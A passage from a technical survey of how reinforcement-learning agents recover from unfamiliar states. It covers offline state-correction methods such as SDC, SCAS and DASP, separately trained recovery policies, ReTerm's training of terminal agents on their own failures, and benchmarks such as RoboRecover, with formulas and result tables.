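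The state problem appears later, when the trained policy runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways for an agent to reach a state outside the dataset: the agent's own untested action, randomness in the environment, or an outside disturbance. Solving the action problem removes only the first. Even a policy that always takes recorded actions in recorded states has learned nothing about what to do in states outside the dataset.

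Even the first state of a test can be missing from the dataset. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of HalfCheetah, whose starting state consists of 17 numbers that vary independently within a small range. A standard dataset has a million transitions but only about 1,000 starting states, so a test will probably begin in one the agent has never seen, although a network can often interpolate between states this close together.

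### Perturb a recorded state and aim for a recorded one

Zhang and colleagues' method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), introduced a recipe that later methods share:

1. Take a recorded state s and add a little random noise to get ŝ = s + βε, where ε is Gaussian noise and β sets its size.
2. Let the policy choose an action in ŝ.
3. Work out which state that action leads to.
4. Adjust the policy so that this state is close to one that followed s in the data.

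Suppose the ant was leaning by 5° in one recorded state and by 4° in the next. Noise changes the 5° to 6°, and the policy learns to choose torques that take the ant from 6° to 4°. This form of recovery needs no uncertainty estimates because the guiding signal is a distance to recorded states.

SDC carries out the third step with a *dynamics model* M, a network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. A second network, U, predicts the next state from s alone, and so represents what usually followed s in the dataset. SDC then solves

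$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\,U(s)\big)\big] \le \eta$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of samples differ. SDC compares two sets of four predicted states and allows an MMD of up to η = 0.05. It also uses CQL to handle actions that are not in the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues tested SDC on a two-dimensional map where the agent has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Every recorded path began at a height of 0.8 or less, but in the test the agent started between 0.8 and 0.9. CQL and BEAR, another method that favours recorded actions, repeated the recorded movements from these greater heights and failed. SDC steered the agent back to the recorded paths and did much better.

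Predicting the next state gets harder as the state gets larger. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it with an *inverse dynamics model*, I(a | s, s′), which receives two states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. For the ant, its output is 8 torques instead of the 105 numbers of the next state. Their method, OSR, trains the policy to imitate this model at perturbed states:

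$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(I(a\mid \hat s,s')\,\|\,\pi(a\mid \hat s)\big)\Big]$$

A variant called OSR-v instead raises the learned values of the actions that the inverse model suggests. Jiang and colleagues prove that the OSR objective pulls the next state back towards the data if the inverse model is correct.

This condition is doubtful because OSR trains its inverse model by perturbing s but keeping the recorded action as the correct answer. For example, suppose a robot always drives straight along the centre of a corridor. If noise moves its recorded position 10 cm to the left, the recorded action is still "straight ahead", which would leave the robot 10 cm off centre. If the dataset contains no steering, the inverse model has no example of the right correction. Such errors can partly cancel out where recorded states surround the perturbed one, but outside the data they all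 point the same way. Some of OSR's benefit may therefore come from keeping the policy's actions steady under small disturbances.

### From familiar states to good ones

SDC treats whatever usually followed a state as a suitable target. This is a problem when the dataset contains a lot of poor behaviour. If a robot toppled after half the recorded visits to a state, matching the data means toppling half the time. SDC's value term discourages this, but the correction doesn't distinguish a fall from a good step.

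Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, favours next states with high values. Let N(s′ | s) be the distribution of next states in the dataset and V(s′) the estimated value of a next state. SCAS looks for a new distribution N* that has a high average value but stays close to N:

$$\max_{N^*}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N^*}\big[V(s')\big] - D_{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,N(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The strength α determines how much value matters. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, the derivative with respect to each N*(s′ | s) has to equal the same constant:

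$$\alpha V(s') - \log N^*(s'\mid s) + \log N(s'\mid s) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for N* gives

$$N^*(s'\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,e^{\alpha V(s')}\,N(s'\mid s)$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. SCAS multiplies the frequency of each next state by the exponential of its value. A next state that never followed s in the data keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it seems.

Suppose two next states are equally common and have values of 1 and 2. At α = 1, their weights are e and e², or 27% and 73% of the total. For the last column of the table, also suppose that one state is a metre left of an obstacle and the other a metre right of it.

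| Strength α | Weight of the state on the left (value 1) | Weight of the state on the right (value 2) | Weighted average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 m, at the obstacle |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 m to the right |
| 5 | 1% | 99% | 0.99 m to the right |

To train the policy, SCAS minimises the divergence between N* and the next state that the policy reaches from ŝ. Only one part of this divergence depends on the policy, so SCAS can equivalently maximise

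$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\log M\big(s'\mid \hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\right]$$

The recorded pairs (s, s′) are already samples from N, so SCAS doesn't need SDC's second network. Z(s) is hard to estimate, so Mao and colleagues replace it with e^{αV(s)}. They also use a dynamics model that predicts a single next state, which turns the logarithm into a squared error. The final term is

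$$R(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha\left(V(s')-V(s)\right)}\,\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big]$$

and training maximises

$$J(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \lambda R(\pi)$$

with α = 5 and λ = 0.25. The paper prints R without the minus sign, but maximising it that way would drive the robot away from the recorded states.

Replacing Z(s) changes how much each state counts. If every recorded visit to a state ends in a fall, reweighting its next states can't teach the policy to recover. But with α = 5, a step from a value of 2 to a value of 1 now has a weight of only e^{−5}, or about 0.007, so SCAS almost ignores it instead of teaching the policy to copy the fall. Mao and colleagues also cap the weight at 50. At the same α, a next state reaches the cap when it is worth about 0.8 more than the current one, and SCAS gives all larger improvements the same weight.

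The squared error is smallest at the weighted average of the recorded next states, which at α = 0 would send the robot into the obstacle. A high α avoids this when one side of the obstacle is clearly better, but if both sides have the same value, the average stays in the middle at any α.

SCAS also discourages untested actions, because their results usually don't match a recorded next state. Mao and colleagues prove that the best policy under this term, without noise, uses only recorded actions. The proof assumes a dynamics model that gives zero probability to anything missing from the data, which a neural network doesn't do. Their experiments are better evidence, because without CQL, the value estimates of SDC and OSR grew out of control early in training, while those of SCAS stayed close to the policy's actual returns.

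### Benchmark results

D4RL is a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. On its scale, a policy scores 0 if it does as well as random actions and 100 if it matches an expert. Mao and colleagues tested on 12 datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D and six from AntMaze, where a simulated ant has to walk through a maze. IQL is a widely used method that learns values only from recorded actions.

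| Method | Robot locomotion, average | AntMaze, average | Training time for one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.1 | 36.3 | 250 min |
| IQL | 59.9 | 65.4 | 100 min |
| SDC | 59.6 | 48.2 | 420 min |
| OSR | 50.6 | 30.9 | 300 min |
| SCAS | 67.5 | 68.5 | 140 min |

Mao and colleagues used the same settings for SCAS on every dataset but tuned SDC and OSR for each one. However, about 87% of SCAS's lead over SDC in locomotion comes from the four Hopper datasets. On most of the HalfCheetah and Walker2D datasets, the two methods score within about two points of each other.

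The comparison with OSR is less certain. On the same 12 locomotion datasets, OSR averages 69.2 and OSR-v averages 71.3 in Jiang and colleagues' paper, both higher than SCAS. Mao and colleagues ran the published OSR code and couldn't reproduce that performance. When they let λ take either of two values for each dataset, SCAS averaged 89.6 on the nine datasets they reported, compared with 88.0 for OSR-v on the same nine in Jiang and colleagues' paper. The gap between the two methods is therefore probably small when both are well tuned.

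The NeoRL benchmark's datasets come from more cautious policies and so cover fewer states. SCAS scored a total of 548.7 over nine datasets, effectively tying with the best competing method, MOBILE, which scored 546.5, although MOBILE had separate settings for each dataset.

Preferring valuable states seems to help. On four AntMaze datasets, SCAS did much worse at α = 0, which removes the preference, than at α = 5. It also did worse at α = 10, perhaps because a few transitions then dominate training. Still, returning to any familiar state, as SDC does, isn't always harmful. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 10% expert data with 90% random data for HalfCheetah, SDC scored 70.2 and CQL 34.7.

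All these scores come from ordinary episodes that nobody disturbed, so they measure recovery only indirectly.

### Tests with disturbances

Jiang and colleagues tested recovery more directly by making the robots take random actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps. The table gives the scores before and after the 20-step disturbance.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
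| Walker2D | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

CQL lost between a third and a half of its score, while SDC lost 9% to 21% and OSR lost at most 6%. With only 5 random steps, SDC and OSR both lost less than 3%. Both methods include CQL, so learning to correct the state evidently helps beyond what CQL does alone.

These are disturbances to a moving robot, not falls. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2D, an episode ends when the robot falls. If Jiang and colleagues kept that rule, the test measured how well the robots stayed upright, not whether they could get up.

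Mao and colleagues added much stronger noise to the policy's actions, with a magnitude of 0.5, for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than CQL, SDC and TD3+BC at each level of disturbance and lost less of its performance. They published these results only as curves and didn't include OSR.

The hardest test of how far from the data SCAS can recover used a point robot in an open rectangular area. All data from a corner region covering a quarter of the area was deleted, and the robot started there. SCAS left the region after 22.8 steps on average and scored 571.9, while IQL took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0. The region was hundreds of times wider than the noise used in training, so corrections can carry over well beyond the perturbed states. But a point robot can travel in a straight line, and its movements follow the same simple rules everywhere in an open area.

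When part of the data is missing, an agent doesn't always have to return to recorded states. *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2023) presents a method meant to make the policy act sensibly in unfamiliar states. The network learns to reconstruct the state it receives as well as choose actions, which encourages features that still work in new states. In a navigation task with several regions removed from the data, the method improved on the competing method by 167%. One of those regions contained the goal, so a policy that always steered back to recorded states could have steered away from the goal.

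### Rewarding density instead of matching a target

Two of the researchers behind OSR later proposed a more flexible objective. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reward the policy for reaching any next state that is common in the data, instead of one that followed the original s. Like the density-gradient method for robot arms, this moves the agent towards familiar regions, but here a network learns which actions do so. For a perturbed state ŝ, the objective is

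$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log d(\hat s')\big]$$

where ŝ′ is the predicted next state and d is the density of states in the dataset. The method, called DASP, uses one model to predict the next state and estimate its density. It also limits the reward, so that the policy doesn't aim for the most common state of all.

On 15 locomotion datasets, DASP averaged 89.0 and SCAS 76.3. Part of this gap may be due to tuning, since Jiang and colleagues chose DASP's main setting separately for each robot. On AntMaze, DASP scored 68.6 and SCAS 68.5. The disturbance test did not include SCAS, and DASP's closest competitor there was a version of OSR with ten value networks. After 20 random steps, DASP scored higher than this version of OSR on HalfCheetah (54.6 to 50.8) and slightly higher on Walker2D (89.1 to 88.6), but lower on Hopper (89.5 to 94.7). DASP is probably the stronger method on ordinary locomotion,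 but these results don't show that it recovers better.

### Small noise doesn't turn a robot over

All four methods create unfamiliar states by adding Gaussian noise. SCAS rescales nearly all its datasets so that each number in the state has a standard deviation of 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the tilt of a robot's torso has a standard deviation of 10° in the data, the noise changes it by about 0.03°. An upside-down torso is 180° from upright, which is 6,000 times the standard deviation of the noise. Mao and colleagues themselves note that many perturbed states are almost the same as the originals.

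Adding more noise doesn't solve this. With a noise standard deviation of 1, SCAS performed much worse on all four AntMaze datasets tested. Zhang and colleagues saw the same with SDC and explain that the target is then too far from the perturbed state to guide the policy. The recipe trains the policy to return in a single step, but no single set of torques can put an overturned ant back on its feet. The best the policy can do is choose the action whose result looks closest to the target, which may not be the first move of a successful flip. Random noise also changes each number in the state separately, so large noise mostly produces physically impossible states, such as an ant with its legs through the floor.

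The dynamics model is another weak point because it learns only from recorded transitions but has to make predictions from perturbed states. From those states, it can wrongly predict a return to safety, as with the simulated car whose predicted image jumped back to a safe place. If the model predicts a safe return after every action, the error is always small, and training does not favor the action that would work.

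Existing checks start only from recorded states. Mao and colleagues found that SCAS scored higher as its dynamics model became more accurate, but they measured accuracy on the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues compared DASP's density scores with scores based on the true dynamics, starting each test in a recorded state, and the two agreed well. For HalfCheetah, they were 0.64 and 0.61 after safe actions, and 0.38 and 0.37 after random ones.

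An engineer with a simulator could test the model by placing the robot in a perturbed state, applying the policy's action and comparing the result with the model's prediction. The model would probably predict poorly for an overturned ant. A dataset of walking contains no example of an ant righting itself, so the model cannot learn that movement until somebody records it.

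## Training recovery by practising on failures

An engineer can supply the missing examples of an ant righting itself by starting some training episodes from the fallen pose, so that training covers this state before the robot encounters it in use. Engineers usually train a separate *recovery policy* on these episodes. The fallen pose becomes in-distribution for the recovery policy, though it is still not a valid state for the original one. Because the original policy doesn't change, it needs no policy consolidation, but the agent does need a rule for switching between the two.

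### Reset policies and safety critics

Early work on this idea had the different goal of sparing people from having to put a robot back in its starting position after every training attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a reset policy to do this, alternating it with the task policy. Each attempt at the task ended in a different place, so the reset policy practised from states that the task policy actually reached.

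The engineer has to specify the target states through the reset policy's reward. For a simulated cheetah running along a 14-metre cliff, that reward depended on the cheetah's distance from the start and whether it was standing, with a penalty for large actions.

The reset policy's value function also indicates whether the robot can still get back. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the value of an action is roughly the probability of returning after it. When this value falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot takes that action. The method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training in a puck-pushing task, and about a tenth as many in the cliff task.

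Eysenbach and colleagues estimated this value with an ensemble, and the agent failed the pushing task when they used only one network. But in the robot simulations, it made little difference whether they used the ensemble's lowest, average or highest estimate. They suggest the ensemble helped mainly by making predictions in new states less biased. They also acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

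Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, removed the need to specify a target state. Their method needs recorded examples of constraint violations instead, such as collisions. A safety critic learns from these to predict risk:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here c_t is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 0.9, a certain collision gives a risk of 0.35 if it is ten steps away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. If the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the recovery policy acts instead and tries to minimise the risk. It can go to any nearby safe state, which is often more practical than returning to the start.

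The method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in six simulated domains and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

However, the formula can't be used to train a fallen robot to get up. If lying on the floor counts as a violation, c_t and the risk are both 1 in every pose on the floor, so the formula doesn't favour kneeling over lying flat. "Recovery" in this work means turning back before an accident, and training episodes end when one happens.

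### Practising from random poses

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained recovery policies for three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that also exists as hardware. The recovery reward leaves out the task's terms for moving forward or following a commanded speed. The remaining terms mainly reward the robot for surviving and staying near its normal pose, so the reward does not use an uncertainty estimate.

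Each practice episode lasts at most 250 steps and starts in a random pose. The simulator draws the joint positions from all or most of their range and varies the torso's height and orientation. The Go1 starts at a height of 0.22 to 0.45 metres, with its torso tilted up to 18° in each direction. The ant starts in more varied orientations, but never overturned. The robots start almost motionless, whereas a robot losing its balance is usually moving.

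After this practice, the recovery policy stays fixed while a new task policy learns with PPO. The recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its normal pose. The region starts small and grows during training, so the recovery policy intervenes often at first and less later. In a test on Ant, the robot fell 29 times as often with a region of constant size as with a growing one.

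| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice steps for the recovery policy | 5 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| Falls during practice | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Falls while learning the task, ordinary PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls while learning the task, SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction, ignoring practice | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction, including practice | 21× | 2.0× | 2.8× |

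The practice falls include only those that happened before the researchers saved the version of each recovery policy they used. Practice continued after that version was saved.

Which reduction matters depends on where the robot practises. If it practises in simulation and then learns its task on hardware, falls during practice do no damage. But all these experiments were simulated, so they don't show how well a recovery policy would transfer to a physical robot.

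Methods without a recovery policy can also keep falls low. Constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected number of falls, had only 838 falls on Ant without a practice phase. However, its return was 1,153, compared with 2,698 for SafeExplorer. On the Go1, it led to more falls than ordinary PPO.

Episodes here end when the robot falls, so the recovery policy learns to catch a robot that is losing its balance, and the experiments don't test whether it can get up. The Ant's safe region also depends almost entirely on height. By the published formula, a torso turned completely upside down at its normal height is only about 0.03 from the normal pose, well within the region's final radius of 0.4. Making this system rescue an overturned ant would require changing the starting poses, the trigger and the rule that ends episodes.

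### Learning while another policy intervenes

The recovery policy's interventions complicate the task policy's training. If the ant stumbles and the recovery policy saves it, an ordinary PPO update could credit the task policy for actions it didn't choose.

Thananjeyan and colleagues relabel the data, recording the task policy's proposed action as if the robot had carried it out. A task policy that proposes driving into a wall then learns that this action leads to the robot being turned away. The relabelling makes sense for their algorithm, which treats the recovery policy as part of the environment. Daneshmand and colleagues show that the same relabelling biases PPO, which assumes the current policy chose every action.

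They remove the bias by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy's gradient. The probability of a whole episode τ is a product of the policies' action probabilities and the physics. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\tau) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{safe}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{safe}} \log \pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t\mid s_t) + \text{physics}$$

Only the first sum depends on the task policy's parameters θ, so the other terms disappear from the gradient:

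$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{safe}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right) G(\tau)\right]$$

G(τ) is the return of the whole episode, including the parts the recovery policy controls, so the task policy still learns from the consequences of an intervention. The result also holds for a deterministic recovery policy.

Interventions reduce the task policy's return because it earns no reward during them. If a recovery takes k steps, the value of the state where it began is γ^k times the value of the state where the task policy regains control. At γ = 0.99, a typical HalfCheetah recovery of 5 steps keeps 95% of that value, but an average Ant recovery of 159 steps keeps only 20%. The Ant task policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid states that trigger recovery.

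The Ant's recovery policy was also unreliable. About 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on the Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the falls to a penalty on large actions that limits how hard the ant can push, but they haven't tested this explanation.

SafeExplorer therefore trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful interventions. On Ant, this mattered more than removing the bias. The full method reached the target return with all ten random seeds, while each version without selective imitation reached it with at most two.

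The imitation also seems to have helped the recovery policy succeed more often. In one run of each version, the ant survived 91% of interventions with the imitation and 70% without it. Both versions used the same recovery policy, so the difference must come from the states in which it took over.

By the end of training, switching off the recovery policy did not measurably change the return on HalfCheetah or Ant, but lowered it by about 11% on the Go1.

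A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On Walker2D, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy before using it, by starting it in states where the robot is about to fall and counting how often it prevents the fall. In their Walker2D study, this test predicted later performance, but the return the recovery policy earned during its own training did not.

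### Uncertainty as a trigger

*SEVI* builds on Recovery RL, but its recovery policy learns offline from recordings of a human operator steering the robot away from near-failures. The reward is −Q_risk, with an added incentive to stay close to the operator's actions.

The recovery policy takes over if either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction is too high:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{epi}}$$

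One network provides both numbers in a single pass. Besides the predicted risk, it outputs three quantities ν, α and β that describe how much evidence supports the prediction, and

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.25 when the evidence is strong (ν = 2) and 1.0 when it is weak (ν = 0.5). The threshold for the USB task is 0.45, so with the weak evidence the recovery policy takes over even if the predicted risk is low. A prediction took 2.6 milliseconds on the physical robot, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for an ensemble.

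The table gives the final success rate and the number of unsafe events during training.

| Trigger for recovery | Pulling out a block | Placing a nut on a peg | Inserting a USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 67%, 270 events | 52%, 450 events | 71%, 56 events |
| Risk only | 77%, 234 events | 63%, 360 events | 66%, 32 events |
| Risk or uncertainty | 81%, 154 events | 67%, 310 events | 83%, 15 events |

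The last two rows use the same recovery policy, so the improvement comes from the trigger. This is good evidence that uncertainty is useful for deciding when to intervene, although the USB results come from only three training runs per method.

Uncertainty works less well as the only trigger. Across the three tasks, the combined trigger had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. That works out to about 695 events with uncertainty alone, compared with 626 with risk alone. Uncertainty seems to help most by catching cases where the risk estimate is wrong.

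*SEVI* uses uncertainty to detect when recovery is needed and predicted risk in the reward that guides it. Predicted risk suits guidance because it rises as an accident gets closer, so it can be used to rank states near the accident. But *SEVI* doesn't test a version with uncertainty in the reward, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked worse.

High uncertainty means that the safety critic has little relevant data, and the recovery policy may have just as little. The robot can therefore correctly detect an unfamiliar state but hand control to a policy that was never trained there. The paper doesn't report separately how often recovery succeeds when only uncertainty triggered it. In a state far from all the demonstrations, stopping and calling the operator may be safer.

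### Practising on the agent's own failures

Random poses and demonstrations are fixed in advance, but an agent's failures change as it learns. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language-model agents that type commands into a terminal and read the output. Such an agent might misdiagnose an error and overwrite a configuration file. Its later commands then run on a damaged system, much as a fallen robot's next actions start from its fallen pose.

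Xie and colleagues start training with demonstrations of how to repair failed attempts. Qwen3.5-9B attempts tasks inside a virtual machine, and the software saves the machine's exact state at the end of each attempt. If the attempt fails an automatic test, a stronger model continues from the saved state. It can read the whole history but doesn't see the test results, so it has to find the mistake itself. Filtering out unsuccessful and poor-quality repairs left about 10,000 examples. The researchers used 6,000 for supervised training and took the tasks for reinforcement learning from the other 4,000.

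During reinforcement learning, the agent makes 16 attempts at each task. If any fail, the software turns one of the failures into a recovery task, which includes the damaged system and the history of what the agent did. These tasks go into a queue that supplies the newest first and discards the oldest when it is full. Each update uses eight ordinary tasks and two recovery tasks.

The agent also makes 16 attempts at each recovery task, all from the same failure. An attempt earns a reward R_i, which training compares with the others:

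$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that failure. The initial demonstrations help the agent succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts.

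The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 20.2% |
| Recovery demonstrations | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery tasks | 34.8% |

The benchmark has only 89 tasks, and recovery practice led to about six more completed tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning. If the two results are independent, that difference is about one standard error and could be due to chance. The total gain over the base model is more convincing, especially because Xie and colleagues also report a rise from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

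Some of this gain may not come from better recovery, since the trained model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with no damaged system to repair. A more direct analysis measured how often the agent recovered from five types of error. Recovery practice gave the highest recovery rate for every type, but except for mistakes in using commands, the agent still recovered from no more than 32% of errors.

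### What each kind of practice costs

| Method | Who supplies the failures | How much practice | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leave no Trace* | The agent, during training | Every training attempt | A reward for returning to the start, and some manual resets |
| *Recovery RL* | Recorded violations, then the agent | Varies by task | Labels for violations |
| *SafeExplorer* | A simulator, within ranges an engineer chooses | 3 to 10 million steps | A reward for a normal pose and a hand-designed safe region |
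| *SEVI* | A human operator | 150 to 200 demonstrations per task | Labelled failures for the safety critic |
| *ReTerm* | The agent, throughout training | About 10,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Exact snapshots, an automatic test and a stronger model |

Learning recovery from demonstrations takes far fewer attempts than learning it from random poses, because each demonstration already shows a successful correction. But someone has to produce the demonstrations, and an operator can't easily demonstrate the eight torques that turn an ant robot over. A simulator that models falls accurately can generate millions of them with little effort. For a mishap involving wet cables or a torn bag, however, building an accurate simulation may be harder than demonstrating the recovery 200 times.

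Training on the agent's own failures avoids having to guess which ones will occur, but those failures must do little harm and be easy to reproduce. ReTerm can restore a computer's exact damaged state and try again 16 times. An engineer could likewise save the states in which a simulated robot falls under its current policy and start the next practice episodes there. A physical robot has to actually fall, and engineers cannot restore its exact position and speed.

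None of the methods prepares an agent for every unforeseen failure. A recovery policy may cope with a new state that resembles those it practised on. For example, an ant trained at many tilts may recover from one slightly steeper. But an ant that has practised only face up has no similar practice to draw on when it is on its back. ReTerm's queue can turn the first failure of a new kind into a practice task, but only during training. After deployment, somebody has to record the failure, recreate it and train the agent again.

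## Testing whether an agent has recovered

An ant robot that gets up after retraining has shown only that it can recover from the pose it practised. Its owner also needs to know whether it can get up from other poses, whether it still walks as well as before, and how much wear the learning caused. A test could go as follows:

1. Draw many OOD states at random and set half of them aside until all training settings are final.
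2. Run the original policy from the held-out states to confirm that it fails there.
3. Run the retrained agent from the same states. Record whether it reaches a valid state and, separately, whether it completes the original task.
4. Run both policies from ordinary starting states to check for forgetting.
5. Count the steps of retraining, the steps each recovery takes, and the falls and hard impacts along the way.

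Testing on held-out states matters because engineers tend to choose settings that happen to suit the states they tune on. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which describes a recovery method for VLAs, checked its settings on two random seeds not used to choose them. The method's gain for the VLA π0.5 was 1.60 percentage points over all the seeds but only 0.70 on those two. The gain held up for the two other policies.

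*SeRO* and *LaMOuR* tested each robot from the same kind of pose it had retrained in. That test is reasonable for methods that retrain after every mishap, but it doesn't show whether the robot could recover from a different fall.

Recording an agent's return to familiar states separately from its task completion helps an engineer find the fault. Suppose two ants each complete the task in 45 of 100 episodes. One gets up 90 times but often can't walk afterwards, so it needs better policy consolidation. The other gets up only 50 times, so it needs a better recovery reward. A partial-progress score, which Hu and colleagues reported for *ReCoVLA* alongside plain success, can also distinguish a near miss from no progress.

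An agent can complete the task after recovery and still have forgotten some of what it learned before. If the two-armed robot always sets the chair upright in the same spot, it could forget how to push chairs from anywhere else and still score well. In *LaMOuR*, Kim and colleagues compare the retrained robot starting from a fallen chair with the original policy starting from an upright one. The comparison doesn't include the retrained robot's success rate when the chair starts upright.

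The last step of the procedure matters most for physical robots. The simulated ant in Daneshmand and colleagues' *SafeExplorer* fell 17,723 times while practising recovery, and a physical robot would be unlikely to survive that many falls.

### What a zeroed learning curve leaves out

Kim and colleagues set reward in OOD states to zero in the learning curves of *SeRO* and *LaMOuR*, so that a robot that collects reward while on the floor doesn't appear to have recovered.

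But a single number combines how often the robot gets up, how long that takes and how well it performs afterwards. Suppose the original ant earns 5 per step, or 5,000 in a 1,000-step episode. Three quite different ants would then have the same average return:

| Behaviour after retraining | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always gets up at once but earns only 4 per step | 4,000 |
| Always gets up after 200 steps, then earns 5 per step | 4,000 |
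| Gets up at once and earns 5 per step in 80% of episodes, never gets up in the rest | 4,000 |

A curve at zero is just as ambiguous. SeRO's humanoid never recovered, but the curve would look the same whether the humanoid lay still or reached its knees in every episode and then fell. Plotting the maximum torso height in each episode would have distinguished these cases and helped explain why the method failed.

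### Why the reward code can't judge success

LaMOuR already uses c_eval, its generated test of validity, to guide retraining. If c_eval were also used to score the final result, an error in it would affect both the training and the score.

Suppose c_eval wrongly accepts a chair that leans against the robot's arm at 40°. In a random sample of states, this pose might come up once in 100, so c_eval would look 99% accurate. But leaning the chair is easier than standing it up, and training could lead the robot to that pose in nearly every episode. c_eval might then count 95% of episodes as recoveries even though the robot almost never gets the chair to its target. An engineer who checked c_eval before retraining should therefore check it again afterwards, on the states that the retrained robot reaches.

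Kim and colleagues avoided this problem on PushChair by counting an episode as a success only if the robot moved the chair to the goal and kept it upright. An engineer can test recovery on its own by running the frozen original policy several times from each state the robot reaches.

### RoboRecover

Comparing several policies is harder, because each makes different kinds of mistakes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often policies controlling a physical arm recovered when they had an opportunity to. π0.5 recovered 30.77% of the time and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, 3.23%. But milder mistakes are easier to recover from, so these rates partly reflect how severe each policy's mistakes were.

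In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put every policy into the same bad state. They record the actions that led to a mistake, reset the simulator and replay those actions up to the *recovery point*, where the robot has clearly gone off course. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. Because the simulated physics produces the state, it can't be an impossible one, such as a hand halfway through a table.

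Replay can drift, so candidates passed only if the gripper and objects ended up within 2 mm of their original positions and the camera images were almost identical. Of the candidates, 97.32% passed.

The benchmark has 1,000 recovery points in LIBERO and 1,000 in RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The test set for each has 200 of these points, drawn from 38 tasks in LIBERO and 34 in RoboTwin. Three annotators chose the points and labelled what had gone wrong, such as the robot reaching for the wrong object or losing its grip.

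The LIBERO test covered four VLAs (π0, π0.5, Being-H0.5 and UnifoLM) and two world-action models, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM, which build on models that predict video. The last column of the table covers only the 42 points from policies' unprovoked failures.

| Policy | Normal start | All recovery points | Unprovoked failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% | 48.6% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% | 58.1% |
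| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | 55.7% |
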